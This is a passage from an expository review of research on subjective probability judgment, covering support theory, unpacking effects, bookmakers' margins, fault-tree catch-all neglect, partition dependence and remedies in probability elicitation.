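Lawyers face a comparable problem when a client receives an offer to settle. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (2002), Fox and Birke report six studies of experienced attorneys, with cases that included personal injury, child custody and antitrust. In three of the studies, as support theory predicts, the attorneys' probabilities totalled about 100% for two complementary outcomes and more for finer divisions. In two others, also as predicted, they gave an outcome a higher probability when its description listed its components. In the sixth, the wording changed their advice. They were more inclined to recommend rejecting the offer when they read details of how the client might win, and accepting it when they read details of how the client might lose. If a claim is worth $100,000 and legal costs are ignored, raising the judged chance of winning from 50% to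 60% raises the claim's expected value from $50,000 to $60,000, so an offer of $55,000 goes from good to bad.

### Money at stake

Tversky and Koehler promised $10 to each of the three most accurate participants in their telephone-number study. The average estimates for the ten digits still totalled 199%. A small chance of $10 is a weak incentive, however, and bets offer a better test.

Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, asked people to judge the probabilities of events and to value bets on them. One study used the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and the other a simulated economy. Under classical decision theory, the values given by anyone who dislikes risk should obey the partition inequality, meaning that bets on the separate parts of an event should be worth no more in total than one bet on the whole.

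Suppose a fan gives a conference a 50% chance of producing the champion, split equally between two teams, and has a utility equal to the square root of the dollar amount. A bet that pays $100 if the conference wins has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5, so it is worth 5², or $25, in cash. A bet on either team alone has an expected utility of 2.5 and is worth $6.25. The two team bets together are worth $12.50, half the value of the conference bet.

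Participants violated the inequality in both studies, so the excess appears in what people think a bet is worth as well as in the percentages they state. The values people put on bets would be weak evidence for support theory on their own, because many people also overpay for a small chance when they know the exact odds, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Fox and Tversky therefore separate two stages, in which people first judge the probability of the event, as support theory describes, and then weight that probability as they would a known risk.

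Bookmakers are on the other side of such bets. For the 2014 World Cup final, the British chain William Hill offered odds of 13 to 10 on Germany, so a winning $10 bet earned $13. A bettor breaks even on average at those odds if Germany has a 43.5% chance of winning (10 in 23). The odds on a draw and on Argentina correspond to 30.8% and 29.4%, for a total of 103.7%. In *How bookies make your money*, Newall (2015) recorded the odds of three large British bookmakers throughout the tournament. The totals averaged about 105% for the three possible results, 128% for exact scores and 148% for the first player to score.

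Ayton (1997), in *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive*, found the same pattern in earlier British football odds. The odds implied a lower probability for a general result than for its components combined, and the gap widened as the number of components grew.

Bookmakers want a total above 100% because the excess is their profit margin, so a margin of 5% is no sign of bad judgment. Support theory is relevant only as an explanation of why the margin is so much larger on bets that divide the outcomes more finely, and it is not the only possible explanation. Ayton found that the total for a horse race also rises with the number of runners. Since a race card names every horse, the 1994 version of support theory implies that the total should stay the same, while the 1997 version allows the rise but doesn't require it.

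Economists can explain larger margins on unlikely outcomes without assuming that bookmakers make errors. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, shows that disagreement among gamblers and caution among bookmakers can together make bets on longshots worse value than those on favourites. Because most exact scores are longshots, splitting a win into scores would then raise the total implied probability even if the bookmaker judged every score correctly.

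Part of the excess on first scorers is also legitimate. Bookmakers refund a bet if the player takes no part before the first goal, so the odds on a substitute reflect his chance of scoring first *if he comes on*. Conditional probabilities of this kind can properly add up to more than 100%. The total reached 183% for the final, in which five substitutes came on before the only goal.

Bettors, rather than bookmakers, may be the ones who misjudge. Newall counted 282 advertisements for particular bets on television and in shop windows, and only eight were for the match result. About 91% were for first scorers, exact scores or a combination of the two, which are the bets with the worst expected losses. The advertised players were more than twice as likely as the average player to score first, and high scores usually appeared beside the name of a strong team. Support theory does not explain why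 anyone would prefer these bets to others of the same type. Newall concludes that the advertisements exploit bettors' liking for outcomes that fit their picture of a match, such as a star scoring first. A bookmaker who knows the true chances can still profit from that liking, so the odds reveal little about how bookmakers themselves judge probabilities.

### Open-minded experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes generally forecast better. They were also more willing to change their minds when events surprised them, revising their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem prescribed, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

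This advantage reversed when Tetlock had experts work through lists of possible futures for a country such as Canada. The foxes inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs did, probably because foxes can see how almost any story might come true, while hedgehogs dismiss stories that don't fit their big idea.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found something similar in judgments about the past. They asked experts how probable it had been that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end more violently than it did. Some experts first broke the violent endings down by whether the fighting would have spread beyond the Caribbean, how many people would have died and whether either side would have used nuclear weapons. They judged a violent ending more probable than the others did, and the effect was greatest among those most comfortable with ambiguity. Nobody knows the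 true chance of war in 1962, so we can't tell whether breaking down the endings corrected an overconfident belief that peace was inevitable or inflated a sound judgment.

### The number of parts

| Judges | Parts | Number of parts | Whole | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (Redelmeier and colleagues) | Survival or death in hospital | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| Bookmakers (Newall) | Match results | 3 | 100% | 105% |
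| Physicians (Redelmeier and colleagues) | Periods of survival | 4 | 100% | 164% |
| Search planners (Hill) | Segments of the search area | 5 | 82% | 107% |
| Search planners (Hill) | Exits from the search area | 5 | 19% | 72% |
| Participants with telephone numbers (Tversky and Koehler) | Numbers of children | 10 | 100% | 199% |
| Bookmakers (Newall) | First scorers | 20 or more | 100% | 148% |
| Bookmakers (Newall) | Exact scores | Many | 100% | 128% |

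In Ayton's football odds, the excess grows with the number of components when the judges and the subject stay the same. Across studies, the number of components predicts the excess poorly. The physicians' probabilities for four outcomes added up to further above 100% than those for 20 or more outcomes from the bookmakers, who would lose customers to a rival if their margins grew too large.

The effect is also larger when the whole is judged less likely. Hill's planners judged five parts in either case, but the probabilities they gave the segments added up to 1.3 times the figure for the whole area, while those for the exits added up to 3.8 times the figure for the whole outside. They had given the whole outside only 19%, yet they gave each exit about 14% on average. People seem reluctant to give a very small number to a possibility that someone has asked them to consider, which is one form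 of the pull toward the middle. With a long list of rare events, a judge who never goes below 5% will reach a total of 100% after 20 of them, even if it is very unlikely that any of the 20 will happen.

### Whether the whole or the sum is closer to the truth

The hunter is fictional, so estimates of the hunter's location can't be checked for accuracy, and Fox and Birke's studies tested only whether attorneys' judgments were consistent. The heart-attack case is more informative because medical journals report how such patients fare. All four groups of physicians overestimated the published frequency of the outcome they judged, so the parts were too high in this case.

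That fact also allows a check on some packed judgments. Physicians who gave a 14% chance of death in hospital were in effect giving survival 86%, assuming that their two-sided judgments total 100%, as the students' did. The true figure for survival must be higher than 86%, since 14% was too high for death. Physicians' separate judgments of the three outcomes in which the patient leaves hospital alive added up to 150%. The packed figure is therefore within 14 points of the truth, while the sum is at least 50 points away.

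The packed figure is less accurate for death within ten years. The 69% for living longer than ten years leaves 31% for dying sooner, which is too low. The three separate judgments add up to 95%, which is too high. The true probability lies between the two and could be closer to either.

Actual family sizes are also on record. In the telephone-number study, participants overestimated the percentage of couples with every number of children except zero, and their largest error was for two children, the most common number. Their estimates for zero, one, two and three children added up to 145%. The true share of couples with three or fewer children cannot exceed 100%, so any packed estimate for that whole group between 56% and 100% would have been closer.

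Lawyers' forecasts offer similar but less direct evidence. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues asked 481 American attorneys how confident they were of reaching their minimum goal in a case that was heading for trial. Those who said 86% to 100% reached it 70% of the time, as UCI News reports in *Elizabeth Loftus*. The survey did not vary the wording, but listing more ways to win would raise estimates that are already too high.

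Predicting details can make people worse at predicting the overall result, even when they don't add the details together. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about 724 professional sports games. Participants who also predicted details, such as the number of hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting more general outcomes, such as which team would win. Fatigue and inattention did not explain the difference.

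Risks that build up over time are the main case in which the packed judgment tends to be too low. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% in each year, independently of the other years, the chance of at least one war in a century is

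1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%

Someone who adds up the yearly figures gets 100% for the century, and someone who uses the yearly figure for the whole century gets 1%. Both are wrong, but 100% is much closer to the correct answer.

This advantage depends on the yearly figure being right. Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They point out that a forecaster whose short-term estimate is too high may benefit from neglecting the passage of time. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 50% chance over five years and 60% over 25. A 50% chance in each of five periods compounds to 97%, so 60% looks far too low. But if the true chance is 10% in each five-year period, the true chance over 25 years is 41%, and the inconsistent answer of 60% is much closer to that than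 97% is.

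## How the choice of categories changes the answer

When people judge one possibility at a time, their answers can total 150% or 200%. Risk analysts often prevent this by giving the judge a complete list of categories and asking for a division of 100% among them. The total is then always 100%, but the shares can still be wrong, and they depend on how the analyst drew up the list. Judges tend to give a cause more total probability when the analyst splits it into two categories, and much less when the analyst leaves it in a catch-all category such as "all other causes".

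### The car that won't start

In the classic demonstration, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students and experienced mechanics a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. The tree had seven main branches, the last of which was "all other problems", and more specific faults appeared under each branch. Participants imagined 100 such cases and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

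Other participants saw a pruned tree, without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Removing these branches doesn't change how often cars fail for those reasons, so participants should have assigned the missing cases to the catch-all. The table gives the average answers in percent.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
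|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | – | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

Students with the full tree gave the three removed branches and the catch-all a combined 46.8%. Students with the pruned tree gave the catch-all 14.0%. Only about 16% of the removed branches' probability moved to the catch-all, and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. In another pruned tree, which lacked those three branches instead, the catch-all should have received 61.1% but got 22.7%.

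The mechanics did better but still moved only about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all. They gave it 21.5%, even though it now included ignition faults. Mechanics with the full tree had given ignition faults alone 24.8%. The students made the same mistake with the starting system. Both results break monotonicity, the rule that a part cannot be more probable than the whole, but only in a comparison between groups.

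Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign so little probability to the catch-all category. The first is availability, meaning that causes the tree doesn't name may not come to mind. The second is ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable may be unsure whether it belongs under "battery" or "all other problems", and may put it under the named category. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever made the tree to have included the important causes, so they infer that little is left over. To separate the three, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story and had people generate causes as a separate task.

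It matters which of the three is at work, because only availability is clearly a failure of judgment. Trusting a competent engineer's list is reasonable, and a judge who files the corroded cable under "battery" is only reading the label broadly. Neither explanation fits the mechanics well, though, because ignition faults are hard to file under "battery" or "fuel system", and mechanics know without a diagram that these faults are common.

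People may also underestimate the probability of the catch-all because they judge it as a whole, as they seem to have done with "some other film" in Brenner and Koehler's Oscar experiments. "All other problems" is even vaguer, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence for it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch gained importance when they presented it as two separate branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. None of this explains that result easily. If listing more faults mainly reminded people of them, the added detail should have had a larger effect too. The number of main headings seems to be what matters.

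### A pull toward equal shares

Partition dependence is the tendency of judged probabilities to drift toward equal shares among whatever categories are offered. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that a judge starts by giving every category the same probability, a starting point they call the "ignorance prior". The judge then adjusts these equal shares to reflect what he or she knows, but not far enough. If there are n categories, the result is a weighted average:

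P(A) = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × e(A)

Here e(A) is the share the judge would give A based on the evidence alone, and λ is the weight of the ignorance prior. A judge with λ = 0 isn't influenced by the categories, and a judge with λ = 1 gives every category an equal share regardless of the evidence.

Suppose a mechanic would attribute 20% of starting failures to the fuel system based only on the evidence that comes to mind, and λ is 0.4. The evidence then contributes 0.6 × 20%, or 12 percentage points, to every answer, and the number of categories determines the rest.

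| Categories offered | Equal share | Judged probability of a fuel fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (fuel system, anything else) | 50% | 32% |
| 4 (fuel system and three others) | 25% | 22% |
| 8 (fuel system and seven others) | 12.5% | 17% |

The mechanic has the same knowledge in all three rows, yet the answer nearly halves. With five categories, the equal share would be 20% and the bias would disappear, but only for this cause. If someone splits "fuel system" into "empty tank" and "other fuel fault", the list has nine categories, two of them for fuel faults. Their combined equal share is 22%, so the judged probability of a fuel fault rises from 17% to 21%, and the total for the other seven categories falls by the same amount.

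The same formula also produces totals above 100% when people judge each cause separately. Each question then has two categories, the cause and everything else, so each answer moves toward 50%. The total for n causes is

1 + λ × (n/2 − 1)

which comes to exactly 100% for two causes and 140% for four if λ is 0.4. This fits the medical students whose answers about surviving and dying in hospital added up to 99%. But it can't replace support theory. For four college majors the formula allows at most 200%, and the judgments about a statistics student in the experiment by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky totalled 218%. Nor does the formula give any reason why the total should be higher for statistics than for French literature.

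A pull toward equal shares cannot explain most of the shortfall on the car tree either. The formula gives every category at least λ/n. Since the students gave vandalism 5.1% on the seven-branch tree, λ was at most 7 × 0.051, or 0.36. Equal shares would give the catch-all and the three branches later removed a combined 57% on the full tree (four of seven branches), and would give the catch-all alone 25% on the pruned tree (one of four). That is a drop of 32 points, so with λ at most 0.36, the pull accounts for less than 12 points of the actual 33-point shortfall. For the mechanics, it accounts for at most 6 of 23 points.

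So the neglect of the catch-all needs a further cause, such as availability. Conversely, Fox and Clemen argue that the older explanations of the fault-tree results (availability, ambiguity and cues about what the researcher expects) cannot fully account for partition dependence. Catch-all neglect and partition dependence shift judgments in the same direction when someone removes branches from a fault tree, which may be why researchers took a long time to separate them.

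An average is not the only way to describe the pull. In *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025), Suleymanov assumes that the judge has a hidden set of probabilities and reports a compromise between staying close to them and spreading probability evenly. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and evenness by entropy. If p stands for the hidden probabilities, q for the reported ones and κ for the weight on evenness, minimising

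Σ q log(q/p) + κ Σ q log q

makes each q proportional to p raised to the power 1/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, that power is one half. Hidden probabilities of 20% and 80% then become 33% and 67%, since the square root of 0.8 is twice the square root of 0.2.

The two rules differ most for very unlikely categories. A judge who averages gives at least λ/n to a category that the evidence rules out, while a judge who follows the power rule gives it zero. But the power rule can't explain the car tree result. Under that rule, a merged category's odds against "battery" can't be lower than those of its largest member alone, so the students' catch-all should have received at least 27%.

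### Two wordings of the same question

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that a researcher can change the categories without listing them. They asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week", and others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". The first wording, which they called the case wording, suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't. The second, the class wording, suggests seven, one for each day. For three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the class wording matched the equal share exactly or nearly, compared with 19% of answers to the case wording.

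These studies were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 people, who each answered every question in one of the two wordings. One question, whether the warmest day would be a weekday, reversed the usual direction because its equal share is one half under the case wording and five sevenths under the class wording. If class wordings simply made people give lower numbers, this answer would have gone down too.

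The last column of the table gives an estimate of λ, calculated by dividing the difference between the two average answers by the difference between the two equal shares. The other figures come from Ding and Feldman.

| Event | Equal shares (case, class) | Average answers (case, class) | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 32%, 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 28%, 25% | 0.08 |
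| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 20%, 18% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 57%, 67% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 50%, 10% | 60%, 48% | 0.31 |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, including the reversed one. However, the difference for IBM is no larger than chance would produce, and the one for lacrosse was statistically significant on only one of two tests. The implied weights vary too much for a single value of λ to describe people in general.

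They are probably too low as well, because many participants did not adopt the categories that the wording suggested. On the question about Sunday, 34% of the people given the case wording answered within five points of one seventh, compared with 48% of those given the class wording. The shares answering within five points of one half were 19% for the case wording and 11% for the class wording. The small change in wording seems to have moved a minority of people from one set of categories to another. The average answer of such a mixed group would fit the formula even if no individual averaged anything.

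An answer near the equal share can be reasonable rather than biased. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather should say one seventh for Sunday, and the class wording brought people closer to that answer. In the job question, participants knew that the company would make offers to 10 of 100 applicants, so the base rate was 10%. The letter they also had, which called the applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways, hardly justifies an average estimate of 60%, or even 48%.

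The replication failed on the question that was closest to a real decision in the original study. Fox and Rottenstreich offered participants a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular stock rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index of 30 companies. More people took the bet under the case wording (23%) than under the class wording (11%), but in the replication the figures were 21% and 24%. Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman did not, which could matter. Ding and Feldman also reminded all participants that the index contains 30 stocks, so those given the case wording may have been thinking of 30 possibilities too.

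The bias toward even division extends beyond probability. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb find it when people allocate money or choices (*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, 2005). But when Reichelson, Zax and colleagues repeated an experiment in which adults and children chose sweets from bowls, they could not reliably reproduce the result (*Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, 2018). They did not question the phenomenon itself, and Ding and Feldman cite a later replication that found it.

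### Whether trading removes the effect

Prediction markets give traders a reason to correct each other's mistakes. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 30%. If partition dependence makes a contract too expensive, a better-informed trader can profit by selling it, which should lower the price.

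In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found that trading did not remove the effect. They ran a short laboratory market and a longer game in which, according to The Journalist's Resource, 456 players traded on the professional basketball playoffs and the football World Cup. In Caltech's example, which concerns the number of games the Miami Heat would win, the range from 4 to 11 could be a single contract or two, one for 4 to 7 wins and one for 8 to 11. Prices implied a higher total probability for a range when the market split it than when it was a single contract.

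Suppose there are four ranges and each gets an equal share of the probability. Two of them together get 50%, but if they are merged, leaving three ranges, their share falls to 33%. Each market can still be internally consistent, because its contract prices can add up to exactly $1 under either division. Someone with access to both markets could make a riskless profit by buying the merged contract and selling the two separate ones. A trader with access to only one market can profit from the bias only by knowing the true probabilities better than the other traders do, and has to risk being wrong.

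The same paper examines two sets of data from outside the laboratory. In the first, professionals at large financial institutions traded economic derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the announcement of a macroeconomic statistic. The second covers 6.3 million racehorse starts from 1992 to 2001. Bettors overrated longshots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they shifted their estimate of each horse's probability of winning toward an equal share for every horse in the race.

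Horses were not randomly assigned to large or small fields, and races with few runners may differ in other ways. Sonnemann and colleagues grant that a specialised theory could explain any one of their four results, but argue that no alternative explains all four. This argument would be stronger if all four results had to share one cause. Since the betting data could have a separate cause, the two experiments are better evidence, because the researchers chose the ranges themselves. An earlier version of the work, *Partition-dependent framing effects in lab and field prediction markets*, concludes only that the effect "can exist and persist" in markets, which is about as much as the experiments support.

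### Designing the categories

Knowing the subject reduces the bias more than knowing probability does. In two of Fox and Clemen's five studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the topic. Leading experts in decision analysis, who elicit probabilities from others for a living, were still susceptible. In the formula, a judge with strong evidence has a low λ, but training in probability provides no evidence about cars or stocks. Even the mechanics, who knew the subject, left much of the catch-all unaccounted for.

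*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained judges could express their uncertainty by giving a lower and an upper probability, and their ranges still depended on the categories. Someone who knows nothing about an event could avoid this by giving a range of 0% to 100% whatever the categories.

A more promising remedy is to use several partitions and compare the answers. If similar groups put fuel faults at 32% with two categories and 22% with four, the 10-point difference must equal λ × (50% − 25%), so λ is 0.4. The ignorance prior contributes 20 points to the first answer and 10 to the second. Subtracting these leaves 12 points in both cases, and dividing by 1 − λ, or 0.6, gives the 20% that the evidence supports. The calculation assumes that λ is the same for both lists and that people think in the categories offered, and the replication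 gives reason to doubt both assumptions. Even without the correction, an analyst can use the difference between the two answers to see how much of the result comes from the list.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, propose a version that needs only one judge. Suppose an engineer gives a 45% chance that a repair will take less than 10 hours and a 65% chance that it will take less than 20. Each figure answers a yes-or-no question, so in their model both include the same contribution from the ignorance prior, λ/2. Subtracting the first figure from the second removes that contribution and leaves a 20% chance that the repair will take between 10 and 20 hours.

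If the engineer gives 35% when asked about that range directly, the extra 15 points equal λ/2, so λ is 0.3. Subtracting 15 points from each answer and dividing by 0.7 gives about 43% for under 10 hours, 29% for 10 to 20 hours and 29% for longer, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. Clemen and Ulu offer preliminary evidence that a method based on such differences reduces partition dependence.

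When one person answers several questions, earlier answers can become starting points for later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, found that this anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires. They recommend using a statistical model to estimate the biases and correct for them afterwards.

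Describing both sides of a question in equal detail can cancel the effect of the wording under support theory, but it is less neutral under partition dependence. If a list has four ways for a bridge to fail and four ways for it to survive, equal shares for all eight categories would give failure a 50% chance. A judge whose evidence puts failure at 5% and whose λ is 0.4 will then say 23%. With one category for failure and seven for survival, the same judge would say 8%. Choosing categories that are about equally likely would work better still, since the pull toward equal shares would then distort the answer very little, but the analyst would need a fairly good idea of the answer in advance.

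An analyst can also ask about the catch-all separately, before asking the judge to divide the remainder among the named categories. This makes the judge consider what the list leaves out. It also raises the catch-all's equal share to 50%, because the question now has only two answers, yes and no. If the students' full-tree answers are taken as the evidence and λ is 0.3, the judged probability of the pruned tree's catch-all would be 48%, close to the 46.8% it should be. For the full tree, it would be 20% instead of 7.8%. A separate question is therefore most useful when the list is seriously incomplete, and can overcorrect when it is not.

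Smithson, in *How Many Alternatives?*, points out that standard probability theory assumes a single, complete division of the possibilities into categories, but in many practical problems of prediction and diagnosis people dispute the categories or cannot complete the list. The seven days of the week are a natural set of equal cases, but there is no comparable way to count the causes of a failure that engineers have never seen. Correcting for the number of categories helps only if there is some reason to prefer one number over another.

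## When listing components lowers the judged probability

In most of the experiments so far, naming more of an event's components raised its judged probability or left it unchanged. Both the 1994 and 1997 versions of support theory allow only these two results. But psychologists have found several ways to write a list that lowers the judged probability.

### Atypical examples

The simplest way to lower the judged probability is to list components that few people would have thought of. In 2001, Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students in England and North Carolina short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, rather than loves all pets. Others got the same question with an example added, either "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or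 some other types of pets".

Across seven such questions, the average judged probability was 56% for the packed description, 57% for the description with a likely example, and 45% for the description with an unlikely example. A child who hates horses hates some type of pet, so naming horses doesn't narrow the event, yet it lowered the judged probability by nearly 12 points.

Two more groups answered the packed question after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included either the likely or the unlikely example. Both groups averaged 55%. Memorising "horses" made no difference, and the judgment fell only when the word was part of the question. This counts against the idea that listing components changes judgments by reminding people of them, although someone who has just memorised "horses" for a memory test may not connect it with Sarah's pets.

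In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern. Listing typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, but listing atypical ones lowered it. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Psychologists call such a drop "implicit superadditivity". The 1997 version of support theory, which Rottenstreich helped to write, rules it out.

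Sloman and colleagues suggest that people read every description narrowly, taking "a disease" to mean typical diseases and a list to mean mainly the items on it, even when the list ends in a catch-all. On this account, the listed cases replace the ones that would otherwise have come to mind, whereas support theory assumes that the listed cases are added to those.

Some invented support values show the difference. Suppose "a disease" brings to mind heart disease, cancer and stroke, with supports of 5, 4 and 3, and all causes of death other than disease have a support of 4. The judged probability of a death from disease is 12/16, or 75%. Now suppose the description lists pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, with supports of 3, 2 and 1. If people consider these along with the first three, the judged probability rises to 18/22, or 82%. If they consider these instead of the first three, it falls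 to 6/10, or 60%. Listing heart disease, cancer and stroke would leave it at 75%, because people already had those in mind.

On this account, listing atypical cases should raise the judgment if those cases bring more support than the ones they displace. Sloman and colleagues confirmed this too, according to later work by Hadjichristidis and colleagues on diverse examples. Time estimates behave similarly. *Unpacking estimates of task duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) found that listing parts of a complex task could raise, lower or not change its estimated duration, and that atypical parts raised the estimate when they were long.

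The list may lead people to read the question more narrowly, as with the businessman's trip to Eastern Europe, even though the question about Sarah also stated the alternative. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reply that this narrower reading is the effect itself, because they claim that people judge a category by the members they think it includes.

### Repairing the theory

Hadjichristidis and colleagues thought a small change to support theory would be enough to account for this effect, and they suggested several. Support could be negative, so that a weak example counts against the category. Listed cases could replace remembered ones, as in the calculation above. Or people could average the support of the cases they consider instead of adding it up.

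Suppose "journalist" has a support of 8 and "realtor" a support of 2. If people average the two, "journalist or realtor" has a support of 5 and should seem less likely than "journalist" alone. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood observed this effect in 1999. Their participants read about Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious single woman, and found more support for her being a journalist than for her being a journalist or a realtor. Replacement can't explain this, because the longer description still names the journalist.

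The reversal did not occur when the question was about a randomly selected American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda, and add when they judge by frequency. If so, the same list could raise one kind of judgment and lower another. It would also explain why the list in "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" raised the judged probability, since people presumably judge causes of death by how common they are. But the list in "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" lowered it, and those are causes of death too, so the distinction does not explain every case.

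### Lists that help a search

Typical examples raise the judgment on some questions. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017) asked 59 people to imagine that a friend can see a scene and names one object in it, such as a pillow. The participants then judged how likely the scene was to contain another object whose name starts with a given letter. For the letter A, the question named no examples, three typical ones (an armchair, an alarm clock and an apple) or three atypical ones (an arch, an airplane and artichokes). Each person answered nine questions, with 20 seconds for each. Typical examples raised the average judgment and atypical examples lowered it, and both differences were between four and five standard errors.

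Typical examples may have helped here, but not with Sarah's pets, because of the category. Common diseases and pets come to mind easily. Few people have a ready list of bedroom objects that start with A, so "alarm clock" gives them something they would have had to search for. A hung jury is also easy to overlook, and mentioning it may have had the same effect in one of Rottenstreich and Tversky's questions. People asked for the probability of a not guilty verdict or a hung jury gave higher answers than people asked for the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict.

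Vague categories may also explain why typical examples sometimes raise the judged probability. Dasgupta and colleagues note that Sloman and colleagues found this rise only when the category's boundaries were fuzzy, so the examples may have widened what people counted as part of the category.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain both directions with a single mechanism. They assume that a judge imagines possibilities one after another, starting from any that the question names, and answers with the share of them that fall inside the category. At each step a new possibility comes up, and the judge moves on to it with probability

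min(1, P(new) / P(current))

A judge thinking of a possibility with a 10% chance will move to one with a 2% chance only one time in five, but will always make the reverse move. A typical example is probable, so the judge stays there longer and counts many possibilities inside the category. The judge leaves an atypical example quickly, often for something outside the category. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters and every wording leads to the same answer, so the theory attributes the wording effects to stopping early.

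Dasgupta and colleagues set the model to 230 steps and six hidden objects in the scene because those values best matched the average judgments, so the directions of the effects are better evidence for the model than their sizes. They also tested whether time pressure and mental load change the effects as the model predicts, with mixed results.

The same mechanism applies to the alternative hypothesis. Under support theory, listing its components should make the focal hypothesis look less likely. But Dasgupta and colleagues report that Windschitl and Chambers found in 2004 that adding implausible alternatives makes the focal hypothesis look more likely. In the model, a judge who starts from a far-fetched alternative soon abandons it and often ends up at the focal hypothesis.

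### Similar and diverse examples

The judged probability also depends on how varied the listed examples are. For the question about the Italian businessman, Hadjichristidis and colleagues compared a list of similar cities, "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", with a diverse list, "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". They had used pilot studies to choose cities so that the two lists were about equally typical and had about equal support. In an experiment with 131 people and 12 questions of this kind, the judged probability averaged about 54% for the diverse lists and about 49% for the similar ones. In a later experiment, 494 people each answered one question about either cars or illnesses, and the figures were 66% for diverse lists and 60% for similar ones.

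A small pilot experiment also included packed descriptions, and their average fell between the other two. Listing three examples from one part of a category may therefore lower the judged probability, while listing three from across the category may raise it. The pilot had only about 30 people in each group, too few to establish this.

To look for the cause, Hadjichristidis and colleagues then asked 102 people whether particular outcomes, such as a holiday in Denmark, would make correct a prediction that someone had gone to "Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country". The two kinds of list led people to interpret the category differently in three of the 12 questions, all of which used vague categories such as a present for a mother. But the advantage of diverse lists was about as large on the other nine questions, so these differences in interpretation can't fully explain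 it.

They also tested whether diverse examples bring more of the category to mind. After judging the probability, participants had 45 seconds to name as many members of the category as they could. Those who had read a diverse list named members from slightly more subcategories, 3.0 on average against 2.8, but this difference did not account for their higher judgments. They also did not find it easier to think of further members. People may instead judge a list by how well it resembles the whole category, and a scattered list resembles "European cities" better than a clustered one does.

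### More detail, more effort

A longer description also takes more work to read. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. For the roll of a die, "a two, a four or a six" brings nothing to mind that "an even number" doesn't, but it is clumsier. Redden and Frederick argue that people take the extra effort as a sign that the event is improbable. On their account, the effort of reading any list lowers the judged probability, which rises overall only if the list also supplies something people would have missed.

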